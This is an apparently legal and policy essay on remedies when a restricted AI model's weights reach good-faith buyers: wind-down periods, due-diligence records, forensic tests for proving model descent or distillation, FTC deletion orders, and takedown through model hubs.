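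The 39% figure should be read with caution because it counts chains, and one dataset can appear in thousands of them. ImageNet-1K, a large collection of pictures, reaches 1,709 applications. The study also compared labels without determining whether anyone had broken the law, and it counted vague labels such as "other" as unknown, although some may refer to real licences. It covered mostly popular models that disclose their training data. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do so, and it is not known whether the rest are better or worse.

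*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, examined whether permissively labelled material comes with the licence text and a copyright notice. It selected, from 124,278 supply chains, the 28,724 in which the dataset, model and application all had one of three common permissive labels. Software then searched the files for a nearly complete licence text and a copyright notice. The licence text was missing for 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models, but for only about 8% of applications. Big companies did no better, as only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 well-known organisations had both the text and the notice.

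The researchers then looked at models that had both. Only 121 of 2,104 links from such a model to an application kept the model's copyright notice. The audit has similar limits to the July study, and its search could miss licence text in files with unusual names. Missing licence text doesn't prove that the developer meant to withhold permission, and for most of the models without it, the developer probably meant to allow reuse. A buyer who relied on the label was careless at worst.

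A model's popularity is not much help either. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card (a page where the developer describes the model), and 85% had an explicit licence. But the cards rarely disclosed in any standard way whether the model had been trained on another model's answers, a problem the researchers call "hidden heritage". The number of downloads was almost unrelated to how thoroughly developers documented risks and safeguards.

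Suppose C buys a model that B made by modifying A's. A good-faith test that accepted any label on a hub would protect almost everyone, including the careless, but C couldn't pass a test that required it to trace every dataset and ancestor. A government register would let C look up one entry instead of investigating dozens of datasets. But B has probably renamed the modified model, and C can't look up A's model unless B discloses that it started from A's weights. The law should require B to disclose this, and C should lose its good-faith status if it bought a model whose origin B refused to reveal.

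In the July study, only a tenth of the datasets without a clear licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite label used such a dataset. If a few restricted models similarly account for most descendants, a hub could inform most of the people who need to know by placing warnings on those models and their declared descendants.

### Five ways to treat B, C and D

Suppose B, C and D all made reasonable checks, and the regulator then publishes an order against A's model. The table shows the main options.

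| Outcome | B, which bought the weights | C, which runs B's version | D, which buys access from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | Keeps the model and may sell copies | Keeps running it | Notices no change |
| Wind-down period | Stops selling now, deletes by a deadline | Serves existing customers until the deadline | Has time to switch |
| Conditional licence | Keeps the model if it passes tests | Runs it under the regulator's conditions | Continues if its use is approved |
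| Compensation for loss | Loses the model, can claim its price | Loses the model, can claim its losses | Loses access, can claim switching costs |
| Immediate loss | Deletes the model now | Switches it off now | Loses access without warning |

**Full protection** is the best option for D's hospitals but the worst for the licensing regime, because A could sell its weights to an honest company that would then supply everyone who would never buy from A directly. Limiting protection to B's own use would close the most obvious route by stopping B from selling copies. But A could still sell an illegal model to as many honest companies as it could find, and each could use it forever. Full protection makes sense only for trivial breaches, such as late paperwork on a model that the regulator would have approved.

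**A wind-down period** gives holders a deadline to stop using the model. It matters most for D, whose software might warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. If C switched off the model immediately, hospital staff would have to return to manual checks they might be out of practice at. D might also rush in a replacement over a weekend. A different model makes different mistakes, so a hasty replacement could put patients at greater risk than a few hours without the software. With 90 days, D could test the new model on old cases and run both models side by side.

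A wind-down still lets people profit from a restricted model for a while. At $5 million a year, C's fees for 90 days come to about $1.2 million. C should pay this into a blocked account, to be held until a court or regulator decides who is entitled to it. C should also accept no new customers, and nobody should copy the model except to make backups needed to keep the service running. The 90 days must run from the date of the order. If each new holder got its own 90 days, B could keep the model in circulation by selling it to one honest buyer after another.

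The FRONTIER Act would allow this approach, because an emergency order must include a timeline for compliance. The Secretary of Commerce could give D's hospitals three months and C's other customers three days. However, the bill does not require the Secretary to consider patients or other bystanders when setting the timeline, and a licensing statute should include that requirement.

**A conditional licence** lets a holder keep the model if the model passes tests and the holder obeys conditions. The regulator might let C serve hospitals but forbid it to transfer the weights, and require it to keep logs and report incidents. This gives C a reason to come forward, which an outright ban doesn't. The risk is that A skips licensing and leaves its customers to deal with the regulator. To prevent this, the tests should be as strict as those for a new model, and A should receive no money. Testing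 could take months, so C would need temporary permission to avoid interrupting D's service.

**Compensation** can be paid by the holder or to the holder. Under the EU's rule on trade secrets, a good-faith holder pays to keep using the secret. A regulator could similarly charge B a fee to keep using the model, but a fee wouldn't make the model any safer, and rich companies could afford it more easily. In the table, compensation is paid to the holder for losing the model. This is the fairest result if A can pay, because A caused the loss. B could claim its $40 million, C its lost profits and D the cost of switching, as long as nobody recovered the same loss twice.

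But A may be unable to pay. Compensation from public funds would protect honest buyers, but it would also give buyers less reason to check the licence. A could also charge B more, because B would value the government's guarantee. It would be better to require anyone who sells a model above the licensing threshold to carry insurance for its customers, since insurers would check the licence first. Holders may also have constitutional claims against the government, depending on the country and how the restriction works. Compensation would help D pay for new software, but it wouldn't prevent harm to patients when the old software stops.

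**Immediate loss** gives buyers the strongest reason to check before they buy, but also a strong reason to keep quiet about a breach they discover afterwards. If B discovered A's breach by accident, B would lose a $40 million model by reporting it, so B might decide not to investigate further. Immediate loss is still right for the most dangerous models and for anyone who bought in bad faith. If a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, even an honest company should not keep an unsupervised copy for another 90 days.

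The three companies need different outcomes. B and C should immediately stop selling, copying and modifying the model, whatever its risk, since every new copy makes the problem worse and hardly anyone depends on future sales. C should then get a short period to wind down service to existing customers, and a longer one for hospitals and other services where a sudden stop could injure someone. If the model is very dangerous, C could block every use except D's and run the service under the regulator's supervision. Anyone who wants to continue after the deadline should have to apply for a conditional licence.

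Extra time should also depend on the holder's honesty. A holder that reports a breach within, say, 14 days of discovering it should get the full wind-down, even if its earlier checks were imperfect. If it hides the breach, it should get no time for its own benefit, though D's hospitals might still need some. The regulator could let C run the service for them at cost during that period, with any profit going to the regulator.

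### A due-diligence file

A due-diligence file is a record of the checks a company made before and after it acquired the model. It gives a court something better than the memories of the people involved. For a purchase like B's, it should contain:

- the exact file names and version, with a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file
- the licence number and a dated copy of the register entry, or the developer's written explanation of why the model needed no licence
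- a signed assurance from the original developer that it trained, released and exported the model lawfully, with the amount of computing it used
- a list of the models that the developer started from, merged in or learned from, including any adapters
- a comparison of the price with similar deals, and the seller's answers to any suspicious facts
- a contract term requiring the seller to pass on official notices within a day and to refund the price if the assurance is false
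- a list of every copy and modified version, with its location and the people who can access it

Even $200,000 of legal and technical work on this file would add only 0.5% to the cost of B's $40 million purchase. C needs most of the same documents from B, plus A's original assurance. B can withhold the price it paid, which C doesn't need to know, but should not be allowed to hide where the weights came from. A small company downloading a free model can't get a signed assurance from anyone, so a saved copy of the model card, the downloaded file's hash and a dated search of the register should be enough, unless something on the download page looks wrong.

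D needs to keep only a page or two of records, showing which model C uses, the licence number C provided and the date D looked it up. C must tell D before switching to another model, or the record soon becomes useless. D should check the register again when it renews the contract, while B and C should check it at least once a month.

The file should count as strong evidence of good faith, but not conclusive proof. B should lose its protection if the file contains both a signed assurance and an email from an engineer who thought the assurance was false. Hospitals also need a backup plan in the file that names a replacement model, records how it performed on the hospital's own cases and lists the staff who can switch to manual checks. D should test the plan at least once a year, because the regulator might give it only a few days to switch.

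## Proving that a model descends from a restricted one

If B renames its version of A's model and hides where the weights came from, a buyer's due-diligence file may contain nothing suspicious. The regulator then needs evidence from the model itself or from the records of the people who handled it. Suppose a new company, F, sells access to a model it says it trained from scratch, but the regulator suspects F started with the leaked copy of A's weights.

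An investigator who has both weight files can usually determine whether F's model descends from A's. An investigator who can only query F's model, as any customer can, will get a much less reliable answer. If F distilled A's model instead of copying it, there may be no decisive test.

### Comparing files and weights

A matching hash is the strongest evidence. If F's file has the same hash as A's, the two files are identical for all practical purposes, and a model hub could run this check on every upload. But a mismatch proves almost nothing, because fine-tuning, compression and merging all change the hash. Hashing each layer separately would catch a few more cases, since some developers fine-tune only part of a model.

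An investigator has to compare the weights themselves to recognise a model that somebody has changed. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that relies on how training begins. A developer first sets the weights to random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, so unit 57 in one model has nothing to do with unit 57 in another that started from different random numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves the units in their places.

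The test pairs each unit in a layer of A's model with the most similar available unit in F's. If F fine-tuned A's model, most units will pair with the unit in the same position. If F trained its own model, the pairs will come out in random order. A standard formula converts the result into a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much order if the models were unrelated. The investigator then combines the p-values from all the layers.

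Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values smaller than a computer can normally represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the original model's training budget. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated. Similar training data therefore doesn't seem to cause false matches.

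Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can weaken this evidence without making the model much worse. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that is harder to evade and works on models of different designs. It still identified a descendant after they replaced and retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks. It also showed which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make a smaller model. However, it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms. The researchers had 141 unrelated pairs to check it on, and even if none produced a false match, the true false-match rate could still be about 2%.

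Quantization should have little effect on either test, because rounding changes each weight only slightly. Merging is harder to assess. Zhu and colleagues detected shared parts in a model that had taken some of its layers from another, but a model that averages in 5% of A's weights would probably show a much fainter match.

Comparing weights also doesn't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. If A had fine-tuned a public model, F's model might match A's only because F started from the same public model. An investigator could subtract the public model's weights from both and check whether the remaining changes also match. Dated copies of the files would help show who copied whom. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2, while two other models of the same size showed no match.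 The test alone would not have shown whether Miqu-70B or Llama 2 came first.

### Planted and natural fingerprints

A developer can plant a fingerprint by training its model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. An investigator can then test a suspect service by sending it the phrase. The developer has to plan this before the weights leave its control, and a company that builds a model illegally has no reason to add a fingerprint, so the method is mainly useful for tracing leaks of properly licensed models. Further training can also erase the fingerprint, and the phrase is of little use once it becomes public.

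Models also acquire fingerprints by accident. They tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so A's model was trained on it in a random order. The investigator measures how much probability F's model assigns to each passage in a sample of A's training text. If the later passages score higher, F's model almost certainly came from A's training run, because an unrelated model could match a random order only by luck.

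The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it adds up over many passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, including some made by averaging several sets of weights. The p-value was about one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose developers had escaped detection only by making them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

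This test works through F's ordinary service, although it needs more questions if the service returns text without probabilities. The main obstacle is that the investigator needs A's training record in its original order. A would gladly supply it after a theft, but not if A itself had broken the rules, so a licensing statute should let the regulator demand it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer with secrets to protect could disclose only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

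The training record also has to match the run that produced the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the developers of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, had apparently trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation. An investigator who relied on that documentation could have compared a suspect model with the wrong training run and wrongly concluded that it did not descend from Pythia-2.8b-deduped.

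"Semantic fingerprinting" predicts missing information about a model, which is different from fingerprinting used to prove descent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 models on Hugging Face, where more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse are empty. Their software predicts missing entries from the setting names in each model's configuration file and the tags on its page. It predicted the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the intended task 91.3% of the time.

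With these predictions, the researchers could see how each model was made from the last in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. But the software takes the links between parent and child models as given and never compares weights. F could have the same configuration as A because both used a popular public design. The method could help a regulator choose which of 300,000 models to examine first, but it does not prove descent.

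### Tests that only ask questions

An investigator who has neither F's weights nor A's training record can still compare how the two models behave. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025) gave pairs of models the same random snippets of text and counted how often both continued with the same token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so they also measured agreement with several unrelated control models. F's model would count as a descendant only if it agreed with A's significantly more often than with any of the controls. On two sets with over 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true descendants.

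A newer test checks whether two models make the same unusual mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for questions to which the original model gives the same wrong answer however the options are arranged, and which an unrelated model answers differently. In one illustration with 40 such questions, a descendant gave the original's answer to 39, while an unrelated model did so for only 10. With 40 random questions, the gap was much smaller, at 32 to 21.

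Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models that developers had modified in various ways. They detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. When they varied things such as the operator's setup of the model, detection reached 93.5% at the same false-alarm rate. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they assumed the operator was not trying to evade the test. F could recognise the questions and change its answers, so an investigator should keep the questions secret and send them from an ordinary customer account.

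More seriously, two models can behave alike without being related. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its outputs than two independently trained models did. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than true descendants do. Control models reduce this danger only if some of them were trained on much the same data as the suspect model. Choosing them takes some judgement, and F's lawyers would surely challenge the choice.

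### Distilled models

A distilled model shares no weights with the original, so comparing their weights will correctly show no match, but F could still have trained on A's answers. Similar answers don't prove distillation, because both models may have learned from the same encyclopaedias and textbooks, or from the millions of AI answers that people have posted online.

Watermarks offer the best prospect of a reliable test. As A's servers generate a reply, the software chooses among likely words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a model trained on enough of these replies picks up a faint trace of it. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic watermarks text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026.

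Chang and colleagues at Meta collected about 1,900 answers from each suspect model and calculated how training on them would shift a small reference model's weights. They compared the direction of that shift with the shifts from the original model's watermarked text and from text marked with 999 decoy keys. The real key has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the closest match by luck.

Researchers distilled 1,200 models of 24 designs for each version of the watermark. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test caught 79% of the models with the most detectable version and 45% with the least detectable. The best earlier test caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. Light compression made almost no difference, and models remained detectable after reinforcement learning. Further training on worked examples reduced detection much more. In one trial, detection fell to 3% at a threshold where chance alone would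 give 5%.

Detection also depends on how much of the training text is marked. With the least detectable version of the watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried it, and detected more than 90% of models when three quarters did, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One benefit is that a developer whose web data happens to include a few of A's answers is unlikely to produce a match. The investigator also has to guess which of A's skills F was trying to copy. The models in the study had learned mathematics from the original, and asking them about programming revealed very little.

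A watermark would not help with D, which collected its answers from C. The watermark comes from the software that generates the text, not from the weights, so C's answers carry A's watermark only if C has installed the same software and key.

*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a short conference paper, reports a small pilot study of a test that doesn't rely on watermarks. Chen and Du trained 50 comparison models on one model's reasoning and another 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled in how well it predicted the original model's reasoning. The test caught every distilled suspect at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. But with 50 comparison models it can't produce a p-value below 2%, however strong the evidence is, and training thousands more would be expensive. It also assumes that the investigator has a log of the questions F asked, and that F trained its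 model in much the same way as the researchers trained theirs.

*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes a method for identifying the individual questions that a developer used for distillation. On one dataset, the method ranked a question from the training set above one from outside it about 86% of the time. It might help an investigator choose questions for a larger test, but its results are too weak to use against F on their own.

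### Access and training records

For distilled models, written records may be better evidence than any test of the model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank paper that favours tougher action against Chinese developers, describes what an AI company can see when someone uses its service: what the customer asks, which account and payment method they use, where the connection comes from, and how usage changes over time. If D sent C two million similar mathematics problems from 500 new accounts in three weeks, those requests would be hard to explain as hospital business.

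CNAS relies heavily on Anthropic's allegations against three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to them and described a network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. These details are more convincing than a similarity in answers, but outsiders can't check the logs. Even if they could, the logs would be evidence only that somebody collected the answers. To prove distillation, an investigator would still have to show that the developer trained on them.

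Test scores don't show whether a model descends from a restricted one. Chinese models do comparatively well on science and programming but worse on abstract puzzles, as you would expect if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract. CNAS accepts that the pattern fits equally well if the developers spent their limited computing on the most profitable skills.

A's own logs may also be incomplete. A customer can reach the same model through a cloud company, and Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' questions and answers with the model's developer. A regulator with legal powers could combine the records of several companies, which the companies are often not allowed to do themselves.

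The most valuable records are F's own. A developer that trained a model from scratch will normally have its data files, saved copies from early in training and large computing bills. If A's model cost $200 million to train and F spent $1 million on one with similar abilities, F almost certainly started from somebody else's work. That could have been a lawful open model, so the bills justify further investigation but don't prove that F's model descends from A's.

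### Two public disputes

In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Other developers soon alleged that it was a lightly disguised copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model from OpenBMB, a group linked to Tsinghua University. They pointed to nearly identical code and configuration files. The similarity was suspicious but not conclusive, because developers can lawfully reuse open code with their own weights.

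OpenBMB then produced better evidence. Its model, MiniCPM, could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips. It had learned to do this from unpublished images that the team had labelled itself. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made many of the same mistakes. This was persuasive because Llama3-V could not have learned to read them from the public internet. The Llama3-V team first replied that it had borrowed only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It later withdrew the model, and two of its members apologised. A developer can prepare for a dispute like this by adding some harmless unpublished material to its training data.

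A year later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It calculated a statistic for each layer of both models and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied building on another company's model. Unrelated models of similar design might well score highly too, so the figure means little unless one knows how often that happens. The weight tests by Zhu and colleagues are more useful to a court because they provide that error rate.

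### Why most matches can be wrong

Even when a test's error rate is known, its matches can mislead an investigator who tests enough models. Suppose a regulator scans 200,000 models on a hub, of which 100 descend from A's. The test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will find 95 descendants but also flag about 1,999 of the 199,900 unrelated models. Only 95 of the 2,094 matches, or fewer than one in 20, will be correct.

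The table repeats the calculation with other figures. The row for Chang and colleagues assumes that all 100 descendants are distilled models and that A watermarked its answers.

| Test | Detection | False-alarm rate | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 95% | 1% | 95 | 1,999 | 4.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.8% | 1% | 88 | 1,999 | 4.2% |
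| Chang and colleagues, most detectable watermark | 79% | 0.1% | 79 | 200 | 28% |
| Very strict test | 95% | One in a million | 95 | 0.2 | 99.8% |

Improving the detection rate hardly matters here. Even if a test found all 100 descendants, about 95% of the models it flagged would not be descendants if it also flagged 1% of the other models. For the same reason, the high precision that Nikolić and colleagues report wouldn't carry over to a scan of a whole hub, where descendants of any one model are much rarer than in their test sets.

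The same test is far more convincing if the regulator already has good reason to suspect a company. If informants name 100 companies and are right about 20, a test with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will flag 19 of the 20 guilty companies and about one of the 80 innocent ones, so around 96% of the matches will be right. A regulator should therefore record, before it sees the result, why it chose a model for testing.

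Two tests based on a model's answers to questions are likely to produce the same errors, because shared training data can cause false matches in both. If their errors were independent, two tests with 1% false alarm rates would both flag an unrelated model only once in 10,000 times, leaving about 20 false matches in the scan, but the actual number is likely to be higher. It is much better to follow a question test with a comparison of weights.

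A claimed false-alarm rate of one in a million also deserves some suspicion. Nobody has checked a million unrelated pairs of frontier models, so the rate has to be calculated mathematically, as it is for the first test by Zhu and colleagues and for the training-order test. The calculation doesn't include human error. If a laboratory mixes up two files once in 5,000 cases, its real error rate is at least 200 times the claimed rate.

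### From a match to an order

A regulator needs only modest evidence to open an inquiry, such as a match on a question test, an informant's tip or a suspicious burst of traffic. The inquiry should put little burden on the company under suspicion. F could send its weights to an approved laboratory that compares them with A's and tells the regulator only the result, which would protect F's trade secrets. With 2,094 matches from a scan, the regulator should start with the most capable and most popular models instead of writing to everyone.

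A temporary hold would stop F from selling or publishing the weights while the laboratory works, but let it keep serving existing customers. The regulator should have to show that descent is more likely than not. A question test can meet this standard for a company the regulator suspected for other reasons, but not for one it found by scanning. The hold should lapse after about two weeks unless the laboratory confirms the match. If the model could help someone cause mass deaths, a court should accept weaker evidence, since nobody can recall the weights once F has published them.

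A final order that takes the model away needs much stronger evidence. For a modified model, the regulator should have an identical file, or a match in the weights or training order with a calculated false-alarm rate below one in a million. A second laboratory should repeat the work with files it obtained independently. The regulator should also rule out a common public ancestor and give F a chance to reply with its own expert. Matching answers should never be enough for a final order, however many questions the investigator asked.

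No published test of distillation comes close to meeting this standard on its own. A regulator would need to combine a watermark match with evidence from people or documents, such as logs that connect F to the accounts and training files that contain A's answers. Some developers who distilled a restricted model will escape as a result, but a lower standard would punish companies because their models resemble A's, and many models will simply because they were trained on the same web pages.

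The regulator should bear the burden of proof throughout. If developers had to prove their innocence after every match, about 1,999 unrelated developers in the scan above would have to do so. Clearing them all would cost around $40 million, at $20,000 each for lawyers and engineers, and many are hobbyists who would delete their models instead.

But only F knows how it trained its model, and it shouldn't benefit from hiding the records. American patent law has a sensible compromise for a similar problem, where a patent covers a method of making something and only the manufacturer knows which method it used. If a court finds a substantial likelihood that the manufacturer used the patented method, and the patent holder has made a reasonable effort to find out but couldn't, the manufacturer has to prove that it used a different method.

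A licensing statute could apply this rule once the regulator has justified a temporary hold. F would then have to hand over its weights and training records, or accept that the court may presume its model descends from the restricted one. Companies above the licensing threshold should have to keep these records for several years. The presumption shouldn't apply to someone like E, who downloaded a file from a stranger and never had training records. E can still hand over the file, which is enough for a weight comparison.

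## Removing copies and modified models

After the regulator has proved which models descend from A's, it still has to get them off other people's computers. A, B, C, E and the model hub have at least six files between them, and making another copy takes very little time. E could send an 800-gigabyte model to a friend in about 18 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and a company with a connection ten times as fast would need less than two hours. If an order takes a week to arrive, people may have made several more copies by then.

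### The order of work

The regulator should stop new copies before it tries to delete old ones, and keep the order confidential until the hubs have disabled the download. If it announced the order earlier, people who wanted the model would hurry to download it. It should also give the file's hash to hubs and cloud companies a day or two before publishing it, because people can use the hash to search for the file.

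| Step | Whom to order | Proof of completion | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze transfers | A, B, C, the hub and their cloud companies | Disabled download pages, transfer logs | Large outgoing transfers after the order |
| List recipients | A and B; the hub for its download records | A sworn list that matches invoices and logs | A payment or transfer with no name attached |
| Notify them | A and B for their customers, the hub for its users | Signed receipts | Returned letters, customers who never reply |
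| Take files down | Hubs and cloud companies | The regulator tries the links itself | The same file under a new name |
| Delete or seal | Every holder within the jurisdiction | A sworn inventory, deletion logs | A backup missing from the inventory |
| Verify | Holders and their cloud companies | Inspections, records from outsiders | Logs that contradict the sworn inventory |
| Watch for copies | Hubs and cloud companies | None that is conclusive | A new upload, or a service that matches the model |

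Mistakes in the list of recipients are the hardest to correct, because a buyer who isn't on it gets no notice and no inspection. A may want to leave out a buyer who paid in secret. If A names three buyers but its servers sent five 800-gigabyte transfers, the regulator should ask where the other two went.

The regulator should not order the destruction of every copy. It needs A's original weights to test whether suspect models were derived from them, and a company that wins an appeal may be entitled to its model back. An approved laboratory could keep one encrypted copy, with the key split between the laboratory and a court so that neither can open the file alone. B could encrypt its fine-tuned version in the same way until its appeal is over.

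### Orders that made companies delete models

No regulator appears to have made a company delete a model because it lacked an AI licence. The closest precedents are privacy and consumer cases, mostly from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first ordered such a deletion in 2019, when it told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data illegally collected from Facebook users. The company had already collapsed, so the order probably changed little.

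Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The company could keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but had to describe what it kept and delete it within 30 days after that duty ended. The FTC (2021) finalized the order in May without changes.

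The order covers Everalbum, its staff and "all other persons in active concert or participation with any of them" who have notice of it. It does not require Everalbum to tell its customers to delete anything. A customer that ran one of the old models on its own servers, and had no further dealings with Everalbum, could probably have kept the model.

Everalbum later changed its name to Paravision and filed a compliance report in 2022. Paravision's only statement about deletion was that it had sent the required confirmations on time. The FTC had the power to demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer, but there is no public sign that it inspected the servers. Paravision also reported that it had not used Ever users' data to train any of the technology it was then selling. Since it had other models to sell, deleting the old ones may not have hurt its business much. C would be in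 a similar position if it could switch to a lawful model.

The 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. A federal court approved the settlement on 3 March, according to the FTC, and WW had to destroy any "affected work product" that used illegally collected data. The law firm Wiley's newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the deletion clause, which sets the same 90-day deadline and requires the same sworn statement as Everalbum's. The clause doesn't mention anyone who might have received a model from WW. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any check that WW complied.

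The order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, went further. Rite Aid settled with the FTC in December 2023. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave it 45 days to delete the photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify all third parties, "other than government entities", that had received any of this material from it. It had to send each of them the complaint and the order, instruct them to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. It also had to give the FTC copies of its instructions.

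An AI order could use most of this wording. The phrase "in whole or in part" would cover B's fine-tuned version, and B would have to pass the order on to C. But the instruction would come from Rite Aid rather than the FTC, so a recipient that ignored it would probably face no penalty unless it was acting in concert with Rite Aid. The clause also covers only companies that received the material directly from Rite Aid's businesses. An AI statute should make the instruction binding on everyone in the chain who receives it. It should also drop the exemption for government entities, because a police force can lose control of a restricted model too.

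Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time. Its order states that the FTC was exercising a regulatory power, so the freeze that bankruptcy places on most claims did not apply. But the order also states that it does not restrain the distribution of assets under the bankruptcy rules. If A's order had the same clause, a trustee might rely on it to sell A's weights, so the clause should not cover any restricted model.

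The FTC also required a sworn statement of deletion from Rite Aid. It announced independent assessments and a yearly certificate from the chief executive, but the assessments cover Rite Aid's information security programme and might not reveal a forgotten copy of a model.

The agency may now be losing interest in this remedy. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) report that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that deleting data and algorithms is viewed as among "the more extreme measures". On the same day, the FTC filed a proposed settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match over the sharing of users' data with a third party. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) describes an order barring the companies from misrepresenting how they handle data, and does not mention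 deleting models.

Clarifai, a face recognition company, received about three million photos from OkCupid in 2014. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), it certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them, even though, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes, nobody had accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai also told the office that it had not shared the data with third parties, but this leaves open whether it had shared the models, and it had 12 years to use them before the deletion.

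### Checking that a model is gone

Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere, but a regulator can check particular machines and punish anyone who signs a false statement. A company that holds such a model should give a sworn inventory of every copy, including backups, adapters and the versions it saved during fine-tuning. An inspector could then compare the inventory with records the company doesn't control, such as its cloud provider's bills. If the company lists three copies but paid to store five, the inspector can ask about the other two. The company's engineers are another good source, so the regulator should pay rewards for information about hidden copies.

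An inspector can check that a disk no longer contains a model's weights by sending it as much random data as it can hold, then asking for randomly chosen parts back. Random data can't be compressed, so a disk that stores all of it has no room left for the model. Filling a 10-terabyte disk this way takes about 22 hours at one gigabit per second. The test works only if the inspector knows the disk's true capacity, and it can't detect a copy that the holder has moved to another disk.

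If B has encrypted the model from the start, a better method is to destroy the key. This makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups, but it doesn't help if an employee saved an unencrypted copy. A licensing regime could require buyers to encrypt the stored weights of large models and keep the keys in hardware that records each use.

Developers can make copies that reappear easier to trace by slightly changing the weights they send each buyer, so that a leaked file shows whose copy it came from. This gives a buyer a reason to delete its copy properly, because a later leak would contradict its sworn statement that it had done so.

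### Hubs and cloud companies

Hubs and large cloud companies are good points of control because there are few of them, they have offices and lawyers, and they keep records. Each also serves thousands of users, so one order can have a large effect. Private copies are harder to control because the regulator usually doesn't know who has them and would need a search warrant for each house.

An order against A alone would achieve very little once the weights are public. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models, unlike those that keep their weights private, often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with the models. The hub can block uploads with the same hash as A's files. Hugging Face splits uploads into small chunks and stores identical chunks only once, so it could also look for files that share many chunks with A's. This would catch a copy with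 only a few changed layers, but probably not a quantized version.

Account records show who uploaded a file and what else they have posted. A hub can suspend the account and email any users who were logged in when they downloaded the model. For users who weren't logged in, it may have only an IP address, which could belong to a university with 30,000 students.

Lineage records help find modified models. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from in a field called "base_model". In their audit of missing licence texts, Jewitt and colleagues started with 148,729 models that had at least one "like" and used this field to trace their ancestors, which added about 3,500 models. A hub could follow the same links in the other direction to list every declared descendant of A's model within minutes. It could then disable their downloads while it checks for mistakes.

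But uploaders fill in the field themselves. If hubs automatically deleted every declared descendant, people would soon stop declaring where their models came from. A hub should let uploaders who declared the link apply for an exemption, and it should suspend those who deliberately hid it.

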